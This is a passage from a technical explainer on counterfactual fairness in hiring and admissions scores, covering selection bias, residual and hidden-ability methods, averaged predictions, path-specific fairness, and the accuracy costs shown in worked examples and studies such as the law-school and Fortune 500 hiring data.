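Every method so far learns from people who applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this undermines most calculations of counterfactuals. The usual models assume that the men in the data, had they been women, would on average have looked like the women in the data. A randomized trial guarantees such similarity because chance decides who gets the treatment, and sex at birth is nearly random across a whole population. But the assumption fails among applicants to a law school, because some of the men would not have applied had they been women. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have been there had they been women.

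The error can hurt the people the method should help. Fawkes and colleagues describe applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who still reach law school are exceptional, and without the disability they would probably have had far better grades than most applicants. The usual model compares them only with applicants who have no disability, so it predicts average grades for them.

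Sometimes the data show that the usual models are wrong. Suppose 24% of applicants are women, as among the new computer science doctoral students in CRA's survey, and that women are half the population. Women then apply 24/76, or about 0.32, times as often as men. The applicants of each gender are comparable only if this ratio holds for every type of person, where a person's "type" is what their résumé would look like if they were a woman. If 40% of the women of one type apply, about 127% of the men of that type would have to apply, which is impossible. The models are wrong if women of any type apply at a rate above about 32%.

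Fawkes and colleagues found such a contradiction in the census data that Valério and colleagues also used. The data include everyone in the census records who meets fixed rules, such as working at least some hours. Women who meet the rules therefore have a 100% chance of inclusion, but the highest chance compatible with the usual models is 47.5%. A model that passes this check may still be wrong, because the check catches only extreme cases.

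The usual models are safe if the data cover everybody or a random sample. Otherwise, the ways selection depends on gender and on the features would have to cancel out, which is hard to argue for a pool of applicants. If neither condition holds, Fawkes and colleagues show that a score built with such a model still satisfies demographic parity among the applicants, but guarantees nothing about the score any one applicant would have got with a different gender. They apply the same objection to methods that separate permitted from forbidden paths, such as treating the choice of department at Berkeley as legitimate.

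Selection causes fewer problems for deleting features than for computing counterfactuals. If gender has no influence on anyone's letter, it has none on the letters of those who apply. But selection does make it harder to find out which features gender influences, and Bob may be right about department. Suppose a quarter of all men and a quarter of all women study information systems, as his graph implies. If women from that department apply twice as often as women from computer science, and men from it apply a third as often as men from computer science, then 40% of the female applicants and 10% of the male ones come from information systems. These are exactly the shares in the toy pool, even though his graph has no arrow from gender to department. To choose between Bob's explanation and Alice's, the university needs to know how many men and women graduated from each department, including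 those who never applied.

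## Keep useful information while blocking the influence of gender or age

Deleting department, grades and experience keeps gender out of the score but also discards the information they carry about merit. Five other methods keep some of that information. They require more causal knowledge than deletion, and most also require each applicant's gender or age when scoring, which the law may not allow.

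### Use residuals instead of features

A residual is what is left of a feature after subtracting the part predicted from the protected attribute. In the earlier example, one applicant had a mark of 75 in a group that averages 72, and the counterfactual mark was 71 in a group that averages 68. Both residuals are 3, so a score that uses the residual comes out the same. Kusner and colleagues built a score of this kind for law schools, and an employer could do the same:

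1. For each feature, fit a model on past applicants that predicts it from the protected attributes alone, for example mark = b + w × gender + e.
2. Subtract the prediction from the applicant's actual value, which leaves the residual e.
3. Train the score on the residuals and on any features that gender and age do not influence.

The second step requires the gender or age of every new applicant, but the employer doesn't need to know whether gender affects the mark through the department or through the markers.

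The method has to assume that gender shifts a feature by the same amount for everyone. In the toy case this is true of experience, where being a woman takes one year from both Anna and Berta, but not of the department. If a computer science degree counts as 1 and an information systems degree as 0, the women's average is 0.6 and the men's 0.9. Anna's residual is then −0.6 and Adam's is 0.1. Since the department is worth 5 points, she is still 3.5 points behind him on it. Her mark is 4 points below his, but the women's average is only 1.2 points below the men's, so another 2.8 points remain. The total gap between Anna and Adam shrinks from 12 points to 6.3. The method makes the group averages equal, but two people with the same background factors can still get different scores.

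Unequal spread causes a similar problem. With the standard deviations of 6 and 4 used earlier, the applicant with 75 would have had 70 in the other group, so the residual would change from 3 to 2. Dividing each residual by its group's standard deviation gives 0.5 in both groups.

If the equation is wrong, gender stays in the residual. Suppose older women lose 6 points because of gender and younger women lose 2, and equal numbers of each apply. The model corrects every woman by the average of 4, so the older women's residuals are 2 points too low and the younger women's 2 points too high. Chiappa and Gillam describe this kind of leak in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) and add a training penalty that makes the distributions of the estimated background factors more similar for men and women. Kusner and colleagues had already criticized an earlier version of that penalty as neither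 necessary nor sufficient, arguing that what matters is whether the equations describe the real causes.

An employer can catch some wrong equations by training a model to predict gender from the residuals. If the model succeeds, either the equations are wrong or the men and women who applied differ in other ways. If it fails, the equations may still be wrong for individuals, as with Anna and Adam.

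Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that subtracting a group average also goes wrong when something else influences both the group and the feature. Suppose an employer wants to remove differences in grading strictness by subtracting each department's average mark. Computer science markers give 4 points more than information systems markers, and both take 2 points off women's work. Women are 40% of the computer science applicants and 80% of those from information systems, so the two averages differ by 4.8 points. Subtracting them overcorrects for strictness by 0.8 points.

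Averages by gender don't have this problem, because nothing on a résumé influences gender. Averages by age do, because year of birth determines age and also affects grades, which have risen over time. This matters little to an employer that also treats year of birth as protected, because it wants to remove the influence of both age and year of birth.

Using residuals can also remove most of the credit for experience. David is 17 years older than Bruno and has nine more years of experience. If each year of age is associated with half a year of experience, age accounts for 8.5 of those nine years, and David keeps credit for only the remaining half year, which is worth 1.5 points.

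### Infer a hidden ability

Kusner and colleagues also tried a model in which several features depend on one unmeasured variable. For law students, they called this variable knowledge (K). They assumed that K, race and sex all affect earlier grades, entrance test scores and first-year grades, and that K has the same distribution in every group. They then estimated K for each student and predicted first-year grades from it.

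A smaller version with two of Alice's features shows the arithmetic. Suppose

mark = group average + 3 × K + noise,
letter = 7 + K + noise,

where K has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for the mark and 1 for the letter. The best estimate is

K = [(mark − group average) / 3 + (letter − 7)] / 3.

Dividing by 3 instead of 2 pulls the estimate toward the average, because both features are noisy. An applicant whose mark is 3 points above the group average and whose letter rates 8 gets (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, whether the mark is 75 in one group or 71 in the other. An applicant with a mark 6 points above average and a letter rated 5 gets 0, because the low letter rating cancels out the high mark. A score built on residuals could still give that applicant full credit for the mark.

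The employer has to know which features reflect the ability and roughly how, and it needs the applicant's gender to choose the group average. It also has to assume that the men and women who apply are equally able, which it cannot confirm from the marks alone. A 4-point gap in marks could arise because gender lowers the marks of equally able people, or because the men and women who apply differ in ability. Suppose weaker women hesitate to apply, which raises the average mark of the women who do from 68 to 70. A woman with 71 is then only 1 point above her group's average instead of 3, and the model treats part of her ability as an effect of gender. Using residuals has the same weakness.

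Researchers also choose what to call the hidden factor. A factor that raises both marks and letter ratings could be talent for research, or ease with academic language learned at home. In another example, Kusner and colleagues inferred "criminality" for men whom the New York police stopped in 2014, partly from whether officers had searched, frisked or arrested them, and they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for that model.

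An ordinary model given both the mark and the gender can learn the correction by itself if the protected attribute doesn't influence the outcome label, as in the red-car example. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts success after graduation, which discrimination does affect. There, the same model also learns to score women lower because of the discrimination they will face.

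### Average the actual and the counterfactual prediction

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, leave the features alone and adjust the prediction. The employer works out what the applicant's features would have been with the other gender, runs its model on both versions, and averages the results:

fair score = P(a) × φ(x, a) + P(a′) × φ(x′, a′)

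Here φ is the model, x and a are the applicant's actual features and gender, x′ and a′ are the counterfactual ones, and P(a) is the share of applicants with gender a. If the model predicts a 0.62 chance of success for the applicant as a man and 0.50 as a woman, the fair score is 0.56 when the groups are equally large and 0.59 when 76% of applicants are men. The actual and counterfactual applicant always get the same score because swapping them only reorders the sum. For age, the employer would have to divide applicants into age bands and average over all the bands.

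If the counterfactuals are right, averaging the scores works with any model, including Alice's. Her model gives Anna 92 and Adam 104, so both get the average, 98, and pass. Berta and Bruno both get 93.5 and fail.

The average is also the most accurate counterfactually fair score under these conditions:

- Gender is independent of the background factors among applicants.
- Only one set of background factors fits each combination of gender and features, so each applicant has exactly one counterfactual.
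- The employer knows that counterfactual.
- φ is the most accurate model possible without any fairness rule, and it may use gender.
- Accuracy means squared error for a numerical outcome, or cross-entropy for a yes-or-no outcome. Cross-entropy penalizes a model more the lower the probability it gave to what happened.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women share the background factors of the applicant above, and 62 of the men and 50 of the women succeed. A fair score must be the same for all 200. The score with the smallest squared error is their overall success rate, 112 out of 200, or 0.56.

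"Most accurate" means closest to the outcome label, even if the label is biased. If past committees took 5 points off every woman's score and there are as many women as men, the averaged score is 2.5 points too low for everyone, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The toy case does not meet the second condition, because if Anna had been a man, she might have studied either subject. Zhou and colleagues think a close but imperfect link between features and background factors would be enough in practice.

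They also prove a limit on the damage from wrong counterfactuals. If no counterfactual mark is off by more than 1 point and the prediction never changes by more than 0.02 per point, the actual and counterfactual scores differ by at most 0.02 on average. The limit is of little use when the graph lacks an arrow. If an employer believed Bob, it would keep Anna in information systems and miss the 9 points that go with the other department.

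Estimated counterfactuals can also combine features in ways the model has rarely seen, such as men in a department that almost no men choose. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the counterfactuals to the training data, labeling each with the real applicant's outcome.

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, average the features instead, so marks of 75 and 71 both become 73. For a weighted sum with groups of equal size, the result is the same either way. With a pass mark of 72, the results differ. The averaged mark of 73 passes, but 75 passes and 71 fails, so averaging the two decisions gives 0.5.

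### Correct a score that already exists

An employer that buys its score from a vendor usually cannot retrain the model. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, correct the finished score from outside. They assume that the employer can recover each applicant's ability from the features and gender. Under their causal model, a score is then counterfactually fair exactly when men and women of the same ability have the same distribution of scores. The correction has four steps:

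1. Sort a sample of applicants into ability levels, and separate men from women within each level.
2. Find the new applicant's rank among people of the same gender and level.
3. Look up the score at that rank for men and for women at that level.
4. Average the two scores, weighted by the groups' shares.

The fair score is Σ P(g) × Q(rank | g, v), where P(g) is the share of people of gender g and Q is the score at a given rank among people of that gender at ability level v. Suppose a woman scores 88 and ranks above 70% of the women at her level, and a man with the same rank among men at that level scores 94. If there are as many women as men, both get a fair score of 91.

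The sample needs no outcome labels, so the employer doesn't have to wait to see how anyone performed, but it does need to be large. If 24% of 400 applicants are women and there are ten ability levels, each level has about ten women. The procedure uses half of them to find ranks and the other half to look up scores. Beyond a certain sample size, halving the guaranteed limit on unfairness takes roughly eight times as many applicants.

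Generali Lince and colleagues build the counterfactual by changing a person's gender and keeping their ability but, unlike the other methods, drawing new luck, such as stress or a distracting neighbor. Their guarantee therefore covers the range of scores that people of one ability get. Anna's score could still differ from the one she would have had as a man with the same luck.

The correction is only as accurate as the ability estimate. If the estimate uses grades from graders who marked women down, it puts women in ability levels that are too low, and the correction matches them with weaker men.

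### Permit some paths and block others

The methods so far remove all of gender's influence. A university might instead accept that gender affects the score through the choice of department and block only the other routes. Take a version of the toy case in which gender also affects the mark through biased markers. In the notation of Loftus and colleagues, the requirement is then

Ŷ(a′, mark(a′, dept(a)), dept(a)) = Ŷ(a, mark(a, dept(a)), dept(a)).

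The left side uses the other gender, a′, in the score and in the marking, but keeps the department the applicant chose with their actual gender, a. If the university permits no path, the requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

The simplest case blocks only the direct effect, which is the influence of gender on the decision when the résumé features stay the same. Gender may still affect the decision through those features. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) train a model while keeping the blocked effect close to zero. If the score is a weighted sum, making the direct effect exactly zero is the same as dropping gender from the model, so unawareness is enough.

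Dropping gender can distort the other weights, though, as when the committees' deduction for women became a penalty for information systems. Chiappa and Isaac describe a procedure that avoids this by training the model with gender and then scoring every applicant as if they had the same gender. Training puts the deduction in the weight for gender, which then affects every score equally. The employer needs gender in the training data but not for new applicants.

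Blocking gender's influence through a feature requires knowing each applicant's gender. Suppose the university allows department to affect the score, but markers take 2 points off women's work. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, in a linear score without gender, the obvious way to block the markers' bias is to give the mark no weight, which also discards the department's legitimate effect on the mark. If gender is an input, the university can instead add 2 points to each woman's mark.

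In Alice's original graph, gender affects the mark only through the department, so if the department is allowed, the mark needs no correction either. Bob thinks gender affects neither. Both professors would then correct only experience, so their disagreement no longer affects the scores. Adding back the year women lost raises Anna and Berta to 95, and they pass along with Bruno, while Adam stays at 104. The university could instead add half a year for women and subtract half a year for men. The ranking would be the same, but Anna, Berta and Bruno would all have 93.5 and fail, so with a fixed cut-off, the choice of reference group affects who passes.

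Nabi and Shpitser instead ignore Anna's own experience and average over the values that the constrained model predicts. Chiappa and Gillam object that this throws away information, so they correct her value rather than ignore it.

Any of these versions can fail if the graph is wrong. If an unrecorded trait, such as motivation, affects both the choice of department and later success, comparing men and women within departments does not isolate the direct effect of gender. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing trait or blocking a wider set of routes whose effect can be calculated, provided the routes' effects all point in the same direction. They reject deleting arrows from the graph just to make the effect calculable. Data alone cannot show which graph is right. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that produce identical data and an identical best score, which is fair under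 one graph and discriminatory under the other.

### Who decides which paths to permit

Kilbertus and colleagues permit a variable if gender influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory", but do not say who "we" are. They describe a skeptical view, which blocks every route of influence unless someone justifies it, and a benevolent view, which allows every route unless someone objects. A route that nobody has discussed, such as one from gender to experience, is blocked under the first view and allowed under the second.

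Nabi and Shpitser think the job determines which information affected by gender an employer may use. A strength test is reasonable for construction work but not for accounting, even though gender affects the result in both cases. They would not let the number of children count against a woman in either job.

One argument for letting the score use department is that applicants chose it and it affects what they know. Kusner and colleagues accept gender's influence through department at Berkeley if the choice is considered to be under the applicant's control, and Chiappa and Gillam called its effect there "not unfair". The argument against using department is that steering may have kept women out of some departments. The university also decides how many points each department is worth. Giving computer science five points is easier to defend if its graduates do better in the PhD program than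 information systems graduates with the same marks, judged by something other than past committees' preferences. The university could also replace department with the courses that the PhD requires, which would give Anna credit for any she took.

Marks are easier to defend when they measure what a candidate has learned, since a program may need that knowledge whatever caused the difference. But Anna's 4 missing points could come from stricter grading, in which case they don't reflect her knowledge. The same defense also fails for differences caused by marker bias. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives an admissions example in which an applicant's race changes only along the route through test scores, so a university that objects to this route can block it and leave others open. To separate knowledge from strict grading and marker bias within the route through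 marks, the university would need evidence such as results from anonymous marking or from an exam that both departments share.

The head of the computer science department can judge which skills a PhD requires, but that expertise doesn't settle whether women should bear the consequences of earlier steering. The head also has an interest in the answer, because permitting every path leaves the score unchanged. Someone outside the department should therefore approve the list of permitted paths, with a reason for each, before anyone sees how it changes the ranking.

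| Method | What the score keeps | What the employer must know | Gender or age needed for new applicants? | What happens if the assumed causes are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant removal | features that gender and age do not influence | which features those are | no | a missed arrow lets gender or age in |
| Residuals | each feature's distance from its group average | group averages, and that the shift is the same for everyone | yes | gender stays in the residuals |
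| Hidden ability | what several features have in common | which features reflect ability, and that the groups are equally able | yes | real differences disappear, or bias counts as ability |
| Averaged predictions | all features | each applicant's counterfactual features | yes | unfairness grows with the error in the counterfactuals |
| Correction of an existing score | rank within gender and ability level | each applicant's ability level | yes | the correction matches people of unequal ability |
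| Permitted paths | permitted features in full, others after correction | the graph, and which paths are acceptable | only if a feature needs correcting | the score blocks too much or too little |

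## Measure what removal costs in accuracy

An employer that deletes department, grades and experience will predict job performance less accurately, and methods that keep part of these features usually lose some accuracy too. Excess error is the prediction error that a fairness rule adds compared with the best unconstrained model. It can be zero or cancel most of the benefit of having a score, depending on how gender affects performance and how much information the fair score discards.

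### Four scores in a model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a candidate's research ability Q, letter quality C and luck e are independent of one another, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the candidates are men, with A = 1, and half are women, with A = 0. Then let

mark = Q + A,
performance = Q + C + b × A + e.

A man gets one more point than a woman of the same ability. The number b is the difference gender makes to performance itself, and it is 0 if gender makes no difference. If b is 1, a man also performs one point better than a woman with the same ability and letter, perhaps because supervisors give men more help.

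The employer sees the mark, the letter and the gender, but not Q or e. It measures error as the average of (performance − score)², and fits a weighted sum to past candidates in four ways:

- With all three inputs, the model can subtract A from the mark to recover Q, so the score is Q + C + b × A. Only luck is left, and the error is 1.
- Under unawareness, the model has to estimate Q + b × A from the mark alone. The best weight is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the mark, or (1 + b/4) / 1.25, since A has a variance of 1/4. With b = 0 the weight is 0.8 and the mark leaves 1 − 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.2 unexplained. With b = 1 the weight is 1 and the mark leaves nothing unexplained.
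- With the residual of the mark and the letter, the score is Q + C + b/2. It is b/2 too high for every woman and b/2 too low for every man, which adds b²/4 to the error.
- With the letter only, the score is C + b/2. It misses by the same b/2 and also misses all of Q, which adds 1 + b²/4.

The gap in the table is the men's average score minus the women's.

| Inputs | Error, b = 0 | Gap, b = 0 | Error, b = 1 | Gap, b = 1 |
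|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, letter and gender | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mark and letter (unawareness) | 1.20 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Residual of the mark, and letter | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Letter only (descendant removal) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

When gender affects the mark but not performance, the most accurate score is also counterfactually fair. It uses gender only to correct the mark, as the insurer in the red-car example could use race to correct for car color. Leaving gender out of the model (unawareness) is less accurate and less fair, because women's lower marks then reduce their predicted performance.

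When b is 1, knowing gender doesn't improve a prediction based on the mark and the letter, because a man's extra point in the mark matches his extra point in performance. Unawareness then gives the lowest possible error but leaves the full one-point gap. Any score that closes the gap must predict the same performance for a man and a woman who will perform differently.

Deletion is the least accurate option in both cases. With b = 0, giving everyone the same score has an error of 3, and the lowest possible error is 1. The letter-only score has an error of 2, so it achieves half of the possible improvement.

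### From prediction error to the people hired

An employer cares more about whom it hires than about squared error. Suppose that b is 0, that Q, C and e follow bell curves, and that the employer hires the top 10% of candidates by score. Hires then perform 2.48 points above the average candidate if the score uses the residual, 2.36 under unawareness and 1.76 with the letter only. Compared with using the residual, using only the letter doubles the squared error but reduces the gain from selecting by 29%.

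The fairness results also differ at the top of the ranking. Under unawareness, the employer selects 15.1% of the men and 4.9% of the women, although both groups perform equally well on average. If it selects only the top 1%, it takes 1.7% of the men and 0.3% of the women, so a man's chance of selection rises from about three times a woman's to more than five times.

In *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, Zhu and Ryzhov (2022) prove that competition can enlarge even a tiny difference between groups. If two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are spread slightly more widely, the best applicant will almost always come from that group when enough people apply for one job.

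Zhu and Ryzhov also prove that the most accurate fair prediction does not always lead to the best fair hiring decision. Their fairness rule is that an applicant's group must not change the chance of being chosen. Under such a rule, the most accurate prediction gives a man and a woman at the same rank in their own groups the same score, even if one is much stronger. This hides a difference that an employer could use to choose between the best man and the best woman. Their hiring rule compares the two directly and sets the performance level at which the employer hires the candidate from the smaller group. In tests that included data on more than 20,000 law students, fairness often barely lowered the performance of those chosen.

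An employer should therefore report both the prediction error of each score it considers and the average outcome of the people that score would have selected.

### The least that counterfactual fairness can cost

Zhou and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a counterfactually fair score must lose, however cleverly someone builds it. For a numerical outcome and squared error, the smallest possible excess error is

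p × (1 − p) × average of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])².

Here p is the share of applicants with A = 1, Y is the outcome, U is the background factors and E is the expected value. The term in brackets is the difference gender makes to one person's expected outcome. The formula requires the same conditions as the proof that averaged predictions are the most accurate fair score.

In the worked model, U consists of Q and C, and gender makes a difference of b for everybody. With b = 1, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25, which equals the excess error of the residual score. With b = 0, it gives zero.

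For a yes-or-no outcome, the minimum increase in cross-entropy is the conditional mutual information between gender and outcome, meaning how much knowing gender helps predict the outcome once the background factors are known. The earlier applicant had a 0.62 chance of success as a man and 0.50 as a woman. If all applicants had these chances and the groups were equally large, giving everyone a score of 0.56 would raise the cross-entropy from 0.679 to 0.686, about 1%.

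The minimum added squared error is highest when the groups are equally large. For b = 1, it falls from 0.25 to 0.18 if women are only 24% of applicants. But the added error is then much larger for women than for men, because the fair score lies closer to what the larger group would get anyway. The score is 0.24 points too low for each man and 0.76 points too high for each woman, so the added squared error is 0.06 for men and 0.58 for women. An average over all applicants hides how poorly the score then predicts women's performance.

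Deletion has an excess error of 1.25 in the same case with equal groups. Of this, 0.25 is the minimum, and the other 1.00 is the variance of Q, the part of the mark that gender did not influence. Fairness did not require removing Q, but the employer lost it by deleting the whole mark.

This avoidable loss depends on which inputs remain. If the university also had a test that gender does not influence and whose results correlate at 0.6 with Q, the loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.64.

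Wrong counterfactuals can raise or lower the excess error. If every counterfactual mark in the b = 1 case is off by half a point, Zhou and colleagues' limit allows up to 0.31 of further excess error. But if the employer wrongly believes that gender has no effect on marks, its counterfactual marks equal the actual ones, its "fair" score is the unaware score, and its excess error is zero, below the true minimum of 0.25. If a fairness method seems to lose no accuracy, the case may be like b = 0, or the method may have left gender in the score.

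An employer can also remove only part of the unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues measure unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' scores. They show that, under their model, the most accurate score with a given amount of remaining unfairness is a mixture of the unconstrained and the fair score. If a share α of the original unfairness remains, the loss of accuracy is (1 − √α)² of the loss from removing all of it. Removing three quarters of the unfairness therefore causes one quarter of the full loss, and removing 90% causes 47%. In the worked model with b = 1, halving the gap between men and women adds 0.0625 to the error, while closing it adds 0.25.

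### Experiments on law students and simulated data

Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from an entrance test and earlier grades. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest. They measured error as the root mean squared error, the square root of the measure used above.

| Score | Error | Increase over the full model |
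|---|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unawareness | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Residuals | 0.918 | 5.2% |
| Hidden ability | 0.929 | 6.4% |

A 5% or 6% rise in error matters because the full model's error is already large. If first-year grades have a standard deviation of about 1, as standardized grades do, always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The full model then explains roughly 24% of the variation in grades, the residual score 16% and the hidden-ability score 14%, so the fair scores lose a third or more of the full model's predictive power.

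The table has no row for descendant removal, which would have left Kusner and colleagues with no features.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by removing gender. In the fitted model, sex had the same weight for men and women on the entrance test, 1.1, and similar weights on earlier grades, 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women. Even the full model's predictions barely changed when the researchers switched a student's sex. Removing the influence of race therefore caused most of the fair scores' loss of accuracy.

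Generali Lince and colleagues repeated the exercise with race alone, comparing Black and white students. They estimated each student's ability once with equations like those of Kusner and colleagues and once with a neural network. Their table sets the error and unfairness of an unconstrained model to 1, so an unfairness of 0.4 means that 40% of that model's unfairness remains.

| Ability estimated with | Method | Error | Unfairness |
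|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Hidden ability only | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| Equations | Same score distribution for both groups, ignoring ability | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Equations | Correction within ability levels | 1.054 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | Hidden ability only | 1.003 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Same score distribution for both groups, ignoring ability | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Neural network | Correction within ability levels | 1.002 | 0.20 |

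With the equations, correcting the finished score raises error by 5.4%, and using a score based only on hidden ability raises it by 8.6%. With the neural network, both increases are 0.3% or less, but 20% to 40% of the unfairness remains. The unfairness figures depend on each method's own estimate of ability, so the two halves of the table use different standards.

Relative errors can also mislead in the other direction. In an artificial test by the same researchers, the corrected score had 101 times the error of the unconstrained model, and the ability-only score had 111 times. The unconstrained model had hardly any error because the random noise in the outcome was at most 0.01. The feature rose with ability in one group and fell with ability in the other, and ignoring that difference unavoidably caused nearly all of the added error.

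Zhou and colleagues tested their formula's predictions on simulated data in which they knew every counterfactual. One of their simulations has the same structure as the worked model with b = 1, so the minimum added error is also 0.25 if the groups are equally large. In another, the outcome depends on the cube of the feature that gender influences, so gender makes an enormous difference to some people. The formula then gives a minimum added error of 10.75, compared with a variance of 1 for the unpredictable part of the outcome. The error that a fairness rule adds can therefore be small or very large, depending on how strongly the protected attribute affects the outcome.

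Three methods removed the unfairness completely when they had the true counterfactuals. One predicts from background factors, one averages the actual and counterfactual features, as Zuo, Khalili and Zhang proposed, and one averages the predictions. The third had the lowest error, as expected in theory. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the counterfactuals, it did best on both accuracy and fairness. When all the counterfactuals were off in the same direction, it was still the most accurate, but the other two were fairer. A wrong equation for gender's effect on marks would produce that kind of error, so an employer that doubts its equations should not choose a method on accuracy alone.

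Uncertainty about the graph adds to the cost of deletion, by 0.07 in the simulations by Zuo, Liu and colleagues described earlier.

### One company's 88,666 applications

Law school grades are a stand-in for hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses real applications to a Fortune 500 company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% after reading the résumé, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

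The researchers trained two models on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and used them to pick interviewees from the applications of 2018 and 2019. The first estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The second did the same but added a bonus for applicants whose chance it could not estimate well, usually because the company had seen few people like them. The bonus lets the company learn about groups it has rarely interviewed.

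| Who chooses the interviewees | Hired after the interview | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs. When the researchers built a version of the second model without them, its estimated hiring rate was only slightly lower. The Black or Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%.

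The rise for Asian applicants has two causes. First, they were more than half of all applicants, so the original model, which used race, gave them smaller bonuses. Without race, their bonuses grew because their schools and employers were less common. Second, the original model gave Asian applicants less credit for attending a highly ranked school, which a model that doesn't use race cannot do.

This version is an example of unawareness. It kept location, education and work history, all of which race or gender may influence. Its small loss of accuracy therefore does not show how much accuracy would fall without those features.

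The study does show that the choice of benchmark matters. Excess error compares a fair score with the best unconstrained model, but this company relied on recruiters to choose applicants. A fair score that gave up half of the ordinary model's 22-point advantage over the recruiters would still have led to a hire after 21% of interviews, about twice the recruiters' rate. The models also had little accuracy to lose, since the ordinary model ranked an interviewed applicant who got the job above one who did not 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

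A rule about outcomes reduced accuracy far more. When Li and colleagues made the ordinary model choose each ethnic group in proportion to its share of applicants, the hiring rate dropped to about 10%. They applied the quota separately to each round of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, regardless of how many strong ones the round contained. A university that admits one class a year could apply a quota to the whole pool and would lose less accuracy.

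### Can a fair rule leave every group worse off?

Requiring a policy to meet a common causal definition of fairness can also make it worse for every stakeholder than some other policy. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), by Hamed Nilforoshan and three colleagues, proves that this happens for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense. In college admissions, the result assumes that every stakeholder values good students and is neutral or positive toward diversity.

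In a small example, a university has 200 places for 400 applicants, with 100 men and 100 women of each of two types. The types differ only in background factors, so each man's counterfactual is a woman of the same type.

| | Chance of graduating as a man | Chance of graduating as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Type 2 | 60% | 70% |

Counterfactual fairness requires the university to treat men and women of the same type alike. If it admits type 1 students, 90 men and 50 women graduate. If it admits type 2 students, 60 men and 70 women graduate. If it admits type 1 men and type 2 women, 90 men and 70 women graduate. Each gender then has the same number of places and at least as many graduates as under either fair policy, and no mix of the two fair policies matches both totals.

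The loss occurs because gender changes who is the stronger candidate. The worked model is one of the exceptions to the proof, because gender moves everyone's mark and performance by the same amount and so does not change who is stronger. Ranking people by the residual and the letter then puts the best men and the best women first, and no other rule with the same number of places for each gender would do better. The proof does not establish how large the loss is, so it could be negligible in a population close to such an exception.

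Nilforoshan and colleagues have a more drastic result. Under one prominent definition of fairness, a university can be forced to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. This can happen when each applicant could have had many different résumés had their gender been different. The definition then requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all those résumés. The applicant with the highest chance can match that average only if all those résumés have the same chance as theirs, and the same argument then applies to each of them. If these links connect all applicants, everyone has the same chance.

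One reply is that counting graduates by gender leaves out the people the better policy harms. A type 1 woman loses a place she would have got as a man. Kusner and colleagues had already argued against settling for guarantees about averages for this reason. The better policy also applies different standards to men and women, which the law may forbid.

Another reply is that the graduation rates can change. If a type 1 woman fails because the program treats her worse than it would treat a man, admitting someone else leaves the cause in place. Silva's proposal that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure would give the program a reason to change. But this reply offers little help to an employer that has to fill a post now, and it does not apply if the program's treatment of women does not affect the rates.

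These replies support treating a person and their counterfactual alike, but they do not justify losing more accuracy than that requires. In the worked model, the letter-only and residual scores both satisfy this rule, but the residual score selects stronger men and stronger women.

### When the outcome label is biased

All of these losses in accuracy depend on the outcome label. Suppose men and women with the same ability and letter perform equally well, but supervisors rate every man half a point too high and every woman half a point too low. The ratings then equal Q + C + A − 0.5 + e, which differs from performance with b = 1 only by the constant.

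An employer that tests its scores against these ratings will find the residual score 0.25 less accurate than the unconstrained score. Against real performance, the residual score is 0.25 more accurate. Its error is 1, while the unconstrained score has an error of 1.25 because it reproduces the supervisors' bias. Deletion still reduces accuracy, but by 0.75 instead of the 1.25 measured against the ratings.

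An employer cannot tell from grades, letters, gender and ratings alone whether a gender gap in the ratings reflects a real difference in performance or bias, because both produce the same data. The employer needs other evidence, such as work samples rated by people who didn't know who produced them.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from policing. A city that estimates crime from arrest records will find more crime wherever it sends more police. A model that predicts those records accurately learns where police were sent, so a fair model that predicts the records less accurately may predict crime better.

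The label in *Hiring as Exploration* has the same weakness. The researchers note that hires depend on managers' discretion and that performance reviews can be biased too. They interpret their results as showing whether a model helps the company find the people it wants. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating, too few to train a model on.

### When the label exists only for people who were hired

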